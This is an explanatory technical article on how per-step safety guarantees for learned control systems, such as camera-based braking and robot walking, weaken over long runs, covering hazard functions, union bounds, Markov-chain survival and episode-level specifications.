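# How per-step safety guarantees weaken over long runs

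## What a per-step guarantee promises

A per-step safety guarantee is an upper limit on the probability that a controlled machine, such as a self-driving car or a taxiing aircraft, does something unsafe during one cycle of its control loop. Engineers rely on such guarantees most when a neural network connects the machine's sensors to its controls, because a network that learned from examples has no written specification and will sometimes be wrong. Passengers care about safety over the whole trip, which contains thousands of cycles.

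### The closed loop

Consider a car that brakes for obstacles by itself. A camera takes a picture of the road, a neural network estimates from the picture what lies ahead, a controller turns the estimate into a braking command, and the car moves. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write this loop as four equations:

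$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \quad \hat{s}_t = h(o_t), \quad u_t = \pi(\hat{s}_t), \quad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state of the car and its surroundings, $e_t$ is whatever else affects the picture (light, rain, dirt on the lens), $o_t$ is the picture, $\hat{s}_t$ is the network's estimate and $u_t$ is the command. Only $e_t$ is random in this model, so all the randomness enters through the picture. The controller acts on the estimate alone. The loop is "closed" because the new state affects the next picture, so a wrong estimate now changes which pictures the network receives later.

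One pass through the four equations is a *step*. Ten steps per second is a realistic pace. *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, lists 10 updates per second for perception and planning and 33 for control commands. Motional, a robotaxi company, runs its planning module every tenth of a second. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of steps a safety claim covers. At ten steps per second, a claim about an hour's drive has $T$ = 36,000.

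Engineers define what counts as unsafe by dividing the possible states into two sets. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls the permitted states the constraint set and the rest the failure set. A *violation* is an entry into the failure set. For the car approaching a stationary obstacle in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the violation is coming within five metres of the obstacle.

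A *perception error* is a wrong output of the network at one step. In that braking study, the controller does not brake on any step at which the network misses the obstacle. A miss has no effect while the obstacle is so far away that the controller would not brake anyway, but a string of misses over the last stretch of road ends in a collision. The rate of perception errors is therefore different from the rate of violations, and a guarantee about one does not by itself cover the other.

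### Hazard and survival

For a whole run, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, define safety as the probability that the state stays in the safe set at every step up to the horizon. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until a death or a breakdown, supplies the link between this number and single steps. The *hazard* $h(t)$ is the probability of a violation at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The *survival probability* $S(T)$ is the probability of no violation through step $T$. The survey *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023) gives the relation between them:

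$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr).$$

If the hazard is 1% at the first step, 2% at the second and 5% at the third, the car survives all three with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92%. Each hazard is a probability *given* survival so far, so the formula holds even if the steps are not independent. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) uses the same product for a robot's planned path, multiplying the chance of being clear at each position, given that the robot has reached it without a collision.

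If the hazard is constant, the survival probability shrinks geometrically as the run gets longer, but real hazards are seldom constant. A car's hazard may be close to zero on an empty road, climb as the car nears a crossing, and drop again afterwards. Its survival probability can only fall, even while the hazard is dropping.

All of this is easy once the hazard is known, but the per-step figure an engineer has is usually not the hazard.

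### Why engineers get per-step figures first

The plainest reason is that a labelled test set is a collection of separate images, so a score on it is a score per image. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) examine an experimental Boeing system that steers airplanes along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. On 11,108 test images, they count how often the network puts the heading in the right one of three classes. For the class coded zero, it does so in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%. These counts don't include the order of the images. To use the rates in a model of the whole taxiing loop, they assume that the images are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

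Requirements documents follow the same pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety case for a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians, using a camera that runs at ten frames per second. The network must recognise pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres and may miss at most 7% of them within 50 metres. One requirement covers more than a single frame. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, or half a second, the network must not miss any pedestrian in more than one image.

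Engineers also like to specify components one at a time, so that they can test each alone and combine the results. For perception, they can do this with a contract, which Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) describe in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* as a rule that assigns a set of acceptable network outputs to each true state. The network's output must always fall in the acceptable set, and any output in that set must lead the controller to a command that keeps the car inside some region $R$ of safe states.

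If both conditions always hold, a rule about single calls is enough for a run of any length, because the car starts in $R$ and each step returns it to $R$. But nobody can prove the first condition for a large network operating in real weather. Engineers instead check against data that it nearly always holds, and the argument can fail at the first exception. Miao and his co-authors built a runtime correction on this idea and tested it on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in violations. It preserved safety in 33 of them, and they suggest that the failures occurred where the contract they had learned from data did not match the network. A contract can also cover more than one call. *ScenicProver* (2025), a verification framework, lets engineers write contracts in temporal logic and evaluates them over a whole recorded run.

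Computing time also limits how far ahead a controller can check, because it has only a fraction of a second to choose its next command. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, point out that the number of possible futures often grows exponentially with how far ahead one looks, and that rare events take a lot of computation to sample. Many controllers therefore enforce a condition on the very next moment, which takes much less computation. The paper on *DADEE* (2024), a method for keeping robots away from obstacles using a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty, states that its theorem covers a single time step and that long-term safety needs a planner that looks further ahead.

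### Averages, and what holds given the history

A *marginal* probability is an average over all situations. A *conditional* probability is the probability given particular information, which for a running system is mainly its history so far. A per-step probability measured on a test set is marginal, but the product formula uses conditional probabilities.

The chance of a miss at a random step can be much lower than the chance of a miss right after another one. Suppose a detector never misses an obstacle in clear air but misses it half the time in fog, and fog covers 2% of all driving. The chance of a miss in a random frame is 1%, so "99% detection at every step" is true of this detector. Now suppose the car has just missed an obstacle. Misses only happen in fog, so the car is in fog, and the fog will still be there a tenth of a second later. The chance of missing the obstacle again is therefore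 about 50%. The average is still 1%, because for every car in fog another 49 are driving in clear air and missing nothing, but that average is of little use to the car in fog.

An average detection rate can hide variation with distance as well as weather. In one experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues replace the real detector with a simulated one whose detection probability falls smoothly with distance, from about 82% at 20 metres to 50% at 35 metres and about 18% at 50 metres. The average over that range, weighting all distances equally, is exactly 50%. A confidence interval computed from all the data in a distance band covers the average for that band but may miss the rate at either end, so Cleaveland and colleagues widen each interval by their estimate of how much the rate changes across the band.

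An average over objects can mislead in the same way. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety measure for perception, describes a car that approaches an intersection without detecting the one vehicle on a collision course with it. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed and false detections, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout, while the proposed safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 in 28 frames.

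Conformal prediction, a popular way to put calibrated error margins around a network's outputs, gives marginal guarantees in its basic form, meaning that they hold on average across cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives the example of a doctor whose prediction intervals are right often enough on average but poor for every patient under 25. A guarantee for each individual case would rule this out, but the paper also cites earlier proofs that no method can give a useful one without assuming something about the distribution of the data. The alternatives are to ask for less, such as a guarantee for each large group of cases, or to make assumptions about how the system behaves.

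A per-step guarantee is useful for a run when the chance of a violation at the next step is at most $p$ after any violation-free history. The hazard at each step is an average over those histories, so it is also at most $p$, and the product formula applies. A 1% miss rate on shuffled test images does not provide this guarantee.

### Chance in the run and chance in the data

An average guarantee can also fail because of bad luck in data collection, before the drive begins. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that marginal coverage does not rule out an unusual batch of training data that leads to wrong intervals on nearly all future cases.

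Careful guarantees keep the two kinds of luck apart by nesting one probability inside another. In *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025), the inner statement is that a new trajectory breaks the certificate's conditions with probability at most $\epsilon$. The outer statement is that the inner one is true with confidence $1-\beta$ over the sampled trajectories from which the certificate came. Peper and his co-authors do something similar for vision-based systems: with a stated confidence in the dataset, the chance of a safe trajectory is at least $1-\beta$. (The letter $\beta$ has swapped roles between the two papers, a common trap in this literature.)

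The inner probability concerns events during the run, so when the inner statement covers only one step, the risk accumulates with every step. The outer probability concerns the dataset, which was drawn once, before the run began. Suppose a certificate holds with 99.9% confidence and, when it holds, limits the chance of a violation to one in a million at each step, whatever the history. At 36,000 steps an hour, the risk is then at most 3.6% over a one-hour drive and at most 36% over ten hours. The 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong does not grow with driving time, but it is shared by every car that uses the certificate. If the dataset was unrepresentative by chance, the limit could be wrong for the whole fleet until someone notices.

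"Once" here means once per estimate, and a method may make many estimates. If Cleaveland and colleagues divide the road into 20 distance bands and want 95% confidence in all of them together, each band needs 99.75%. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier method for using the same confidence allowance at several stages as if each stage had its own. The confidence also may not carry over to a new environment, so Peper and colleagues attach a separate confidence to the claim that their model still fits there.

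Wu and his co-authors propose a certificate for a system known only through samples. With confidence $1-\delta$ over the samples, for at least a fraction $1-\alpha_1$ of the states in the safe set, the next state is also safe with probability at least $1-\alpha_2$. Here $\delta$ concerns randomness in the samples, and $\alpha_2$ concerns randomness in the run. The difficulty comes from $\alpha_1$, the fraction of the safe set that the one-step promise may leave out. Wu and colleagues argue that one can reapply the certificate at each step because that fraction does not depend on where the system goes, but they acknowledge that this does not make every trajectory safe. If the promise fails on 1% of states, the certificate does not prevent a controller from steering a car into those states and keeping it there, and then the probability that the car becomes unsafe has little to do with 1%.

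### From one step to a run

Wang, Jing and colleagues point out that a system can meet its safety condition with high probability at each moment while the risk still builds up over time. Some methods bound how fast this risk grows. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which screens a learned driver's actions $n$ steps ahead, derives an upper limit on the chance of any violation that grows in proportion to the number of $n$-step blocks. With ten-step blocks, a risk of one in a thousand per block and ten steps per second, the limit reaches 100% in just under 17 minutes and is uninformative from then on.

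The car will not necessarily have crashed by then, because a limit of this kind adds up risks as if they never overlapped, and they usually do. de Groot and colleagues cite a result about planners that check a path point by point. As the planner checks more points on the same path, with the same obstacles, the sum of the collision probabilities grows without bound. An estimate that treats the points as independent approaches a collision probability of 1, whatever the true probability is.

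## How the chance of a violation-free run falls with its length

What a per-step limit guarantees over a long run depends on which probability it limits. If it limits the hazard, which is the chance of a violation at a step given none so far, the lower bound on the survival probability shrinks geometrically with the number of steps. If it limits the average violation rate at each step, the bound is lower and reaches zero after a finite number of steps.

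### The chain rule

Let $A_t$ be the event that a run has had no violation through step $t$. A run that is clean through step $t$ was also clean through step $t-1$, so

$$P(A_t) = P(A_t \mid A_{t-1})\,P(A_{t-1}) = \bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)\,P(A_{t-1}).$$

Every run starts safe, so $P(A_0) = 1$. Applying the equation $T$ times then gives the product formula for survival, without assuming that the steps are independent.

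Now suppose an engineer can show that the chance of a violation at the next step is at most $p$, whatever violation-free history came before. Every factor in the product is then at least $1-p$, and

$$S(T) \ge (1-p)^T.$$

The same argument also gives a lower bound on the chance of a violation. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that overlook safety instructions from earlier in a conversation. It shows that if the chance of a violation is at least $\epsilon$ after every safe history, the probability of a violation within $n$ steps is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. It adds that $n$ counts only the occasions on which a violation is possible, which may be far fewer than the turns in the conversation. Likewise, a parked car's control loop may keep running, but the chance of a violation at each of those steps is about zero, so they leave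 the chance of a violation-free run almost unchanged.

The hard part is showing that $p$ holds after every safe history. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems with known dynamics and random disturbances whose distribution is known only from samples. The method uses the samples to compute a set of safe states. With 99.9% confidence, from every state in the set, the next state is also in the set with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Because this bound holds at every state in the set, the probability of staying in the set for $k$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon)^k$. The paper reports lower bounds of 0.9509 over five steps for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 0.857 over three steps for $\epsilon = 0.05$.

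The same paper contains a guarantee that looks almost identical but covers only one step. It holds with 99.9% confidence for each state taken separately. The 0.1% of datasets for which it fails may differ from state to state, so a single dataset could give a wrong limit somewhere in the set even though the limit for any given state is very probably right. Nobody picks in advance which states a run visits, and it may reach one where the limit is wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore do not extend this guarantee to longer runs.

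They also show why an engineer might accept a nonzero $\epsilon$. In one of their examples, the set of states that the system provably never leaves, under any possible disturbance, fills about 45% of the safe region. Allowing a 1% chance of leaving at each step enlarges the set to about 65%, but the guaranteed probability of staying in it for 100 steps is then only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### Average rates and the union bound

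Often the engineer has only a marginal rate: at each step, averaged over all runs, the system is in violation with probability $p$. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, still applies. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

$$S(T) \ge 1 - Tp.$$

*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to robots that keep a safety margin around moving obstacles. If the margin is wide enough with probability $1-\alpha$ at each of $k$ moments, the chance that it is too narrow at one or more of them is at most $k\alpha$.

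Marginal rates alone cannot support a higher floor. If the rate is exactly $p$ at every step, survival can lie anywhere between $\max(0, 1-Tp)$ and $1-p$. Take $p$ = 10⁻⁴ and a run of 10,000 steps, and compare two fleets:

- In one fleet, one machine in 10,000 has a defect that keeps it in the failure set at every step, and the rest never fail. Survival is 99.99%.
- In the other fleet, every machine has exactly one violation per run, at a step that chance picks uniformly. Survival is zero.

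If violations were independent from step to step, the chance of a violation-free run of 10,000 steps would be 36.8%. An engineer who recorded only the per-step violation rate would measure one in 10,000 in all three cases.

The hazards, however, are very different. In the fleet with the rare defect, the hazard is 10⁻⁴ at the first step and zero from then on, because every defective machine has already failed. In the fleet with one violation per machine, a machine that is still clean at step $t$ has its violation somewhere in the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so its hazard is $1/(T-t+1)$. That starts at one in 10,000, reaches one half at the second-to-last step and is 1 at the last. The marginal rate never moves from 10⁻⁴. (For shorter runs, with $Tp$ below 1, survival is exactly $1-Tp$ if only a fraction $Tp$ of the machines have the single violation.)

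It is easy to apply the product formula to a marginal error rate without checking that the errors are independent. In a 2021 blog post, *Is ML Algorithm-based Perception Safe?*, Ngo considers a perception system that is right 90% of the time and runs ten times per second. He puts the probability of at least one wrong detection in an hour at $1 - 0.9^{36000}$, which leaves a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁴⁷ for an error-free hour. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. The 90% figure alone would also allow nine hours in ten to be error-free, if all the errors fell in the tenth, though a real detector is unlikely to behave that way. The calculation also counts wrong detections, which do not necessarily lead to violations.

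Combining the collision probabilities at points along a path can greatly overstate the risk of the whole run. In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) planned paths past obstacles for a simulated robot, aiming for a 1% chance of collision. Simulating whole runs gave a collision probability of 1.01%. Adding up the marginal collision probabilities at points along the path gave 22.67%, and combining them as if they were independent gave 20.35%. A robot that drifts too close to an obstacle is usually too close at several neighbouring points, and both formulas count each of those points as a separate chance of collision.

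They also tested an estimate that uses, at each point, the probability of a collision given that the previous point was clear, and it gave 2.04%. Conditioning on just one earlier point removed most of the error, which is good evidence for working with hazards instead of marginal rates. The estimate is still an approximation and can underestimate the risk. For a robot with momentum in three dimensions, it averaged 0.59% against a true value of 0.66%. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) avoids the double counting differently, by assuming that at each point a collision can happen only in the area the robot has newly swept.

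### Constant hazard: survival, mean time and half-life

The table shows what a per-step figure of 10⁻⁴ implies about the chance of a violation-free run, first when the figure is an upper limit on the chance of a violation at the next step after any safe history, and then when it is a marginal rate.

| Steps | Time at ten steps per second | Survival if the hazard is at most 10⁻⁴ | Survival if the marginal rate is 10⁻⁴ |
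|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 min 40 s | at least 0.905 | 0.900 to 0.9999 |
| 10,000 | 16 min 40 s | at least 0.368 | 0 to 0.9999 |
| 100,000 | 2 h 47 min | at least 0.000045 | 0 to 0.9999 |

Making the run ten times longer raises the hazard-based floor, $(1-p)^T$, to the tenth power. For small $p$, this floor is very close to $e^{-Tp}$, so it depends almost entirely on the product $Tp$. It is always at least $1-Tp$, and the two are nearly equal while $Tp$ is small. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives both bounds for conversations with language models and uses the linear one to estimate quickly how long a guarantee stays useful. By that estimate, a guarantee that each turn is safe with probability at least $\beta$ stays useful for well under $1/(1-\beta)$ turns.

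Engineers usually need the calculation in reverse. To guarantee a survival probability $S$ over $T$ steps, the hazard must be at most

$$p = 1 - S^{1/T}.$$

A 99% chance of completing an hour of 36,000 steps without a violation corresponds to a violation probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per step, or one in 3.6 million. If a system is safe at each step with probability 99.99%, its violation probability per step is about 360 times too high to meet this target.

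The union bound gives almost the same requirement, 0.01/36,000, which also rounds to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. So when the target is high, a marginal rate supports nearly as good a floor as a hazard limit of the same size. But the marginal rate doesn't determine how far the true chance of a violation-free run is above that floor. At a marginal rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, the true risk of a violation over the hour could be 1% or 36,000 times smaller.

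With a constant hazard $p$, the first violation comes at step $t$ with probability $(1-p)^{t-1}p$. The mean time to violation is $1/p$ steps. The half-life, the number of steps after which half of all runs have had a violation, is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{0.693}{p}.$$

For $p$ = 10⁻⁴, the mean is 10,000 steps (just under 17 minutes) and the half-life is about 6,930 steps (about 11.5 minutes).

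The mean time to violation overstates how long a typical run lasts without one. About 63% of runs have a violation before they reach the mean, which a few very long runs pull up. The chance of a violation-free run stays at 99% or higher only through the first 100 steps, or ten seconds. For 99% of runs to finish without a violation, the mean time to violation must be about a hundred times the length of the run. For the hour's drive, that is almost 100 hours.

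If $p$ is an upper limit on the hazard, the mean time to the first violation is at least $1/p$ steps. If $p$ is only a marginal rate, the guaranteed mean is about half that. The fleet with one violation per machine has this lower mean because its violations are spread uniformly over 10,000 steps, and so occur halfway through on average.

A constant hazard also means that the chance of a violation at the next step doesn't depend on how long the run has gone without one. A car that has driven safely for an hour is as likely to drive safely for the next hour as it was for the first.

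### Hazards that change

When the hazard varies, survival depends mainly on its sum over the run. Since $1-x \le e^{-x}$,

$$S(T) \le \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(t)\Bigr),$$

and for small hazards the two sides are almost equal. Suppose a car's hazard is 10⁻⁸ on open road and 10⁻⁴ at crossings, and an hour's drive includes 100 steps at crossings. The hazards sum to about 0.0104, so survival is about 99%. Ten seconds of the hour account for more than 96% of the risk, and making the open road ten times safer would barely change the total.

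The sum of the hazards also determines whether a run can stay free of violations forever. If the sum grows without bound, the exponential goes to zero and a violation is certain to happen eventually. Shen and colleagues prove this using lower limits on the hazard after every safe history. If every hazard is below one and the sum is finite, the chance of survival levels off above zero. This is because, far enough into the run, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. By the union bound, a system that survives to that point has more than an even chance of surviving forever. Its chance of reaching that point is also positive, because it is the product of finitely many factors, none of them zero.

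Shen and colleagues give the example of hazards that halve at every step (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). A violation is possible at every step, yet the chance of a violation-free run never drops below about 28.9%, and almost all of the decline comes in the first ten steps.

A hazard that shrinks towards zero does not guarantee a positive chance of never having a violation. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without bound, though very slowly, and the chance of surviving through step $T$ is exactly $1/(T+1)$. This chance falls to zero, so a violation is certain to happen eventually, but it falls so slowly that the mean time to violation is infinite.

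If a machine faces the same noise every day, there is usually no reason to expect the hazard to fade. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the probability of surviving over an unlimited horizon is zero unless the system can reach a region it never leaves.

The hazard may change during a language-model agent's run, but the evidence is inconclusive. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs and locate the fault that led to each failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. If faults were rare and equally likely at every step, the median would be near the halfway point, so the early steps seem more dangerous. However, a constant hazard could produce the same median if it were high enough for about 98% of runs to develop a fault. The data can't show which explanation is right because they include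 only failed runs.

### Systems that move between safe states

Many hazards depend on a condition that comes and goes. For example, a walking robot seldom falls while its gait is steady, but it may well fall just after a stumble. A Markov chain is a simple model of this. The system is always in one of a set of states, and the probabilities for its next state depend only on its current one. The matrix $Q$ contains the probabilities of moving from each safe state to each safe state in one step. The chance of a violation on the next step from a given safe state is 1 minus the sum of that state's row.

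Let the robot have two safe states, steady and stumbling, with

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0.5 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A steady robot stays steady with probability 99%, stumbles with probability 1% and never falls directly. A stumbling robot recovers with probability 50%, keeps stumbling with probability 40% and falls with probability 10%.

If the robot starts steady, its hazard is zero at the first step and 0.1% at the second, because it may have stumbled at the first. The hazard is about 0.139%, 0.154% and 0.160% over the next three steps, and it levels off at about 0.164%. By then, about 1.64% of the robots still walking are stumbling at any moment, and a tenth of those fall at the next step, so each step multiplies the number of survivors by about 0.99836.

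That number is the largest eigenvalue of $Q$. The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 1.39\lambda + 0.391 = 0$, which gives about 0.99836 and 0.39164, and survival from a steady start is

$$S(T) \approx 1.0027 \times 0.99836^T - 0.0027 \times 0.39164^T.$$

The second term becomes negligible within a few steps. The probability of surviving 1,000 steps without a fall is about 0.19. The half-life is about 423 steps, and the mean time to a fall is 610 steps. For a robot that starts out stumbling, the mean is 510 steps and the probability of surviving 1,000 steps is about 0.16. The starting state changes the multiplier in front but not the rate of decay.

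A check of only the next step from a steady gait finds no risk, although about 81% of robots fall within 1,000 steps. A limit that holds in every safe state must also cover a stumbling robot, so $p$ = 0.1, and the lower bound on the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a fall is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. This bound is valid but too low to be useful, because the robot spends so few of its steps stumbling.

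The pattern holds for any finite chain in which every safe state can lead to every other and a violation is possible from at least one of them. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) states the theorem, which follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem on matrices. Exactly one starting distribution over the safe states, called the quasi-stationary distribution, stays the same among the runs that have not yet had a violation. A run that starts from this distribution has probability exactly $\gamma^T$ of surviving $T$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the largest eigenvalue of $Q$. From any other starting distribution, the survival probability still decays at the rate $\gamma$ in the long run.

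*Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (2011), a survey that credits the finite-state results to Darroch and Seneta, warns that the eigenvalue is a poor guide to how long a typical run lasts if failures come much faster than the mix of states settles. In that case, most runs end before the steady rate sets in.

Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, applied the eigenvalue method to simple walking machines on rough ground, including a rimless, eight-spoked wheel rolling down a slope that changes randomly at each step. They divided the wheel's speed into 250 values and added a state for having stopped. The largest eigenvalue below one was 0.999998446, which gives a mean of roughly 640,000 steps before failure. The next eigenvalue was about 0.5, so the influence of the starting speed roughly halves with every step, and the wheel's chance of failing at each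 step settles to its long-run value almost immediately.

Because the eigenvalue is so close to one, small modelling errors can greatly change the estimated mean time to failure. Lowering the eigenvalue by one millionth would reduce the wheel's mean time to failure to about 390,000 steps, and raising it by the same amount would increase it to about 1.8 million. Byl and Tedrake mention that their way of dividing up the speeds adds a little noise to the model.

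Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, used the same method on neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker. They built a finite chain from the states the walker could reach under various pushes, with one full gait cycle as a step. In a test with a push in 60% of cycles, the walker lasted an average of 32 cycles with a network trained without pushes and about 10,467 with one trained with pushes.

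They then gave the second network weaker pushes, in 40% of cycles. The model predicted that the walker would never fall if the pushes were all forward or all backward. When a run included both kinds at the same total rate, the model predicted a fall after 32,260 cycles on average. Testing each kind in separate runs would have missed these falls, because they happen only when one kind of push leaves the walker in a state from which the other can bring it down.

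## Per-step, average-rate and whole-episode specifications

A promise of "at most a 1% risk of a violation" could refer to the next step, a step chosen in advance, a whole trip, or the share of time a car spends in the failure set. A system can meet one of these requirements and badly fail another, so a specification has to state which quantity it limits.

Let $V_t$ be 1 if the system is in the failure set at step $t$ and 0 if it is not. The number of violating steps in a run is $N_T = V_1 + \dots + V_T$, which includes every step spent in the failure set, not just the first. Five requirements are common:

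| Name | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard limit | $P(V_t = 1 \mid \text{history}) \le p$ for every $t$ and every violation-free history |
| Marginal limit | $P(V_t = 1) \le p$ for every $t$ |
| Episode limit | $P(N_T \ge 1) \le \delta$ |
| Count limit | $E[N_T] \le m$ |
| Rate limit | $\limsup_{T \to \infty} N_T/T \le \alpha$ with probability 1 |

*Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (Shi and Jones, 2025) also defines a stricter rate limit, under which the fraction of violating steps may not exceed $\alpha$ at any point in the run. With $\alpha$ = 5%, the first violation cannot occur before step 20.

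### Which limits imply which

Some limits imply others in any system. A violation at step $t$ is also a violation during the run, so an episode limit of $\delta$ implies a marginal limit of $\delta$. A marginal limit of $p$ implies a count limit of $Tp$, because the expected number of violating steps is the sum of the per-step violation probabilities. A count limit of $m$ implies an episode limit of $m$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) prove this last implication with the union bound in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It also follows because every run with a violation has at least one violating step. A hazard limit of $p$ implies an episode limit of $1-(1-p)^T$, by the product formula.

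The other implications fail, or hold only with a much weaker limit. Here are four systems over a run of 1,000 steps:

| System | Highest hazard | Highest marginal rate | Chance of any violation | Expected violating steps | Long-run fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: 1% of machines violate at every step, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10 | 100% for 1% of machines, 0 for the rest |
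| Spread: each step is a violation with probability 1%, independently | 1% | 1% | 99.996% | 10 | 1% |
| Permanent: the same hazard, but the first violation lasts forever | 1% | 99.996% | 99.996% | 901 | 100% |
| Periodic: every 100th step is a violation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 | 1% |

The concentrated and spread systems have the same marginal rate and the same expected count of violations, so a limit on either cannot distinguish them. Yet 99% of runs are free of violations in the concentrated system, compared with about 0.004% in the spread system.

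The concentrated system also shows that a marginal limit does not imply a rate limit, because the defective machines are always in violation. Shi and Jones note that the implication holds under conditions such as ergodicity, which roughly means that each machine, over a long enough run, goes through the same mix of states as the whole fleet. A sound machine in the concentrated system never becomes defective, so the system is not ergodic.

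The permanent system meets a 1% hazard limit but has a marginal rate close to 100% by the end of the run, because a hazard limit covers only the time before the first violation. If the limit also holds after violations have occurred, it implies both a marginal limit and a rate limit of $p$.

In the periodic system, the long-run fraction is 1% although a violation at step 100 is certain. A rate limit doesn't restrict any finite stretch of time, so a car that is in violation for its first 36,000 steps and never again has a long-run fraction of zero. Episode and count limits apply only up to step $T$.

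Even when the episode risk is low, the risk in particular circumstances can also be very high. Suppose 1% of drives cross an icy bridge, and every car that reaches the ice skids off the road at the next step. The episode risk is 1%, but for a car that has just reached the ice, the risk at the next step is 100%.

### "Always safe" in temporal logic

Engineers often write safety requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. The formula $\mathbf{G}\,\text{safe}$, read "always safe", is true of a run if every state in it is safe. The bounded version, $\mathbf{G}^{\le T}\,\text{safe}$, covers only the first $T$ steps. To add probability, engineers use an operator such as $\mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\dots]$, which is true at a state if runs from that state satisfy the bracketed formula with probability at least 99%.

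The meaning depends on where this operator goes:

- $\mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{G}^{\le 1000}\,\text{safe}]$ is an episode limit. At least 99% of runs have no violation in 1,000 steps.
- $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{X}\,\text{safe}]$, where $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step", requires a 99% chance of a safe next step from every state the system reaches. It works as a hazard limit, and the guaranteed chance of a violation-free run of 1,000 steps is only about 0.004%.
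- $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{G}^{\le 100}\,\text{safe}]$ requires a 99% chance, from every state the system reaches, that the next 100 steps are all safe. A run of 1,000 steps contains ten such stretches, so the guarantee for the run is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

A marginal limit requires a 99% chance of safety at each step, but each probability is calculated from the start of the run rather than from the state the system has reached.

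Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the probability operator on the outside, limiting the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state over a run of unlimited length. They point out that avoiding unsafe states also covers more complicated safety rules if the state includes enough memory. For example, "never miss a pedestrian in two frames in a row" becomes a rule about single states once the state records whether the last frame was a miss.

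### Joint and individual chance constraints

The same distinction appears in work on model predictive control, in which a controller plans a sequence of commands, carries out the first one and then plans again from the new state. A chance constraint requires the plan to satisfy some condition with at least a given probability. In *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, Wang and Gros (2021) distinguish chance constraints that apply at each moment from a mission-wide constraint, which limits the probability of any violation before the mission ends. They consider the mission-wide form more meaningful but harder to handle, because it involves the probabilities of entire trajectories.

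The term "joint chance constraint" can mislead because papers use it for different kinds of limit. In *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020), it is a per-step limit that covers several conditions at once, such as staying inside both edges of a lane, and must hold at every moment separately. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), it covers every step of the controller's prediction horizon. Even this may be far short of an episode limit, since a controller that plans five seconds ahead covers only five seconds of an hour's drive.

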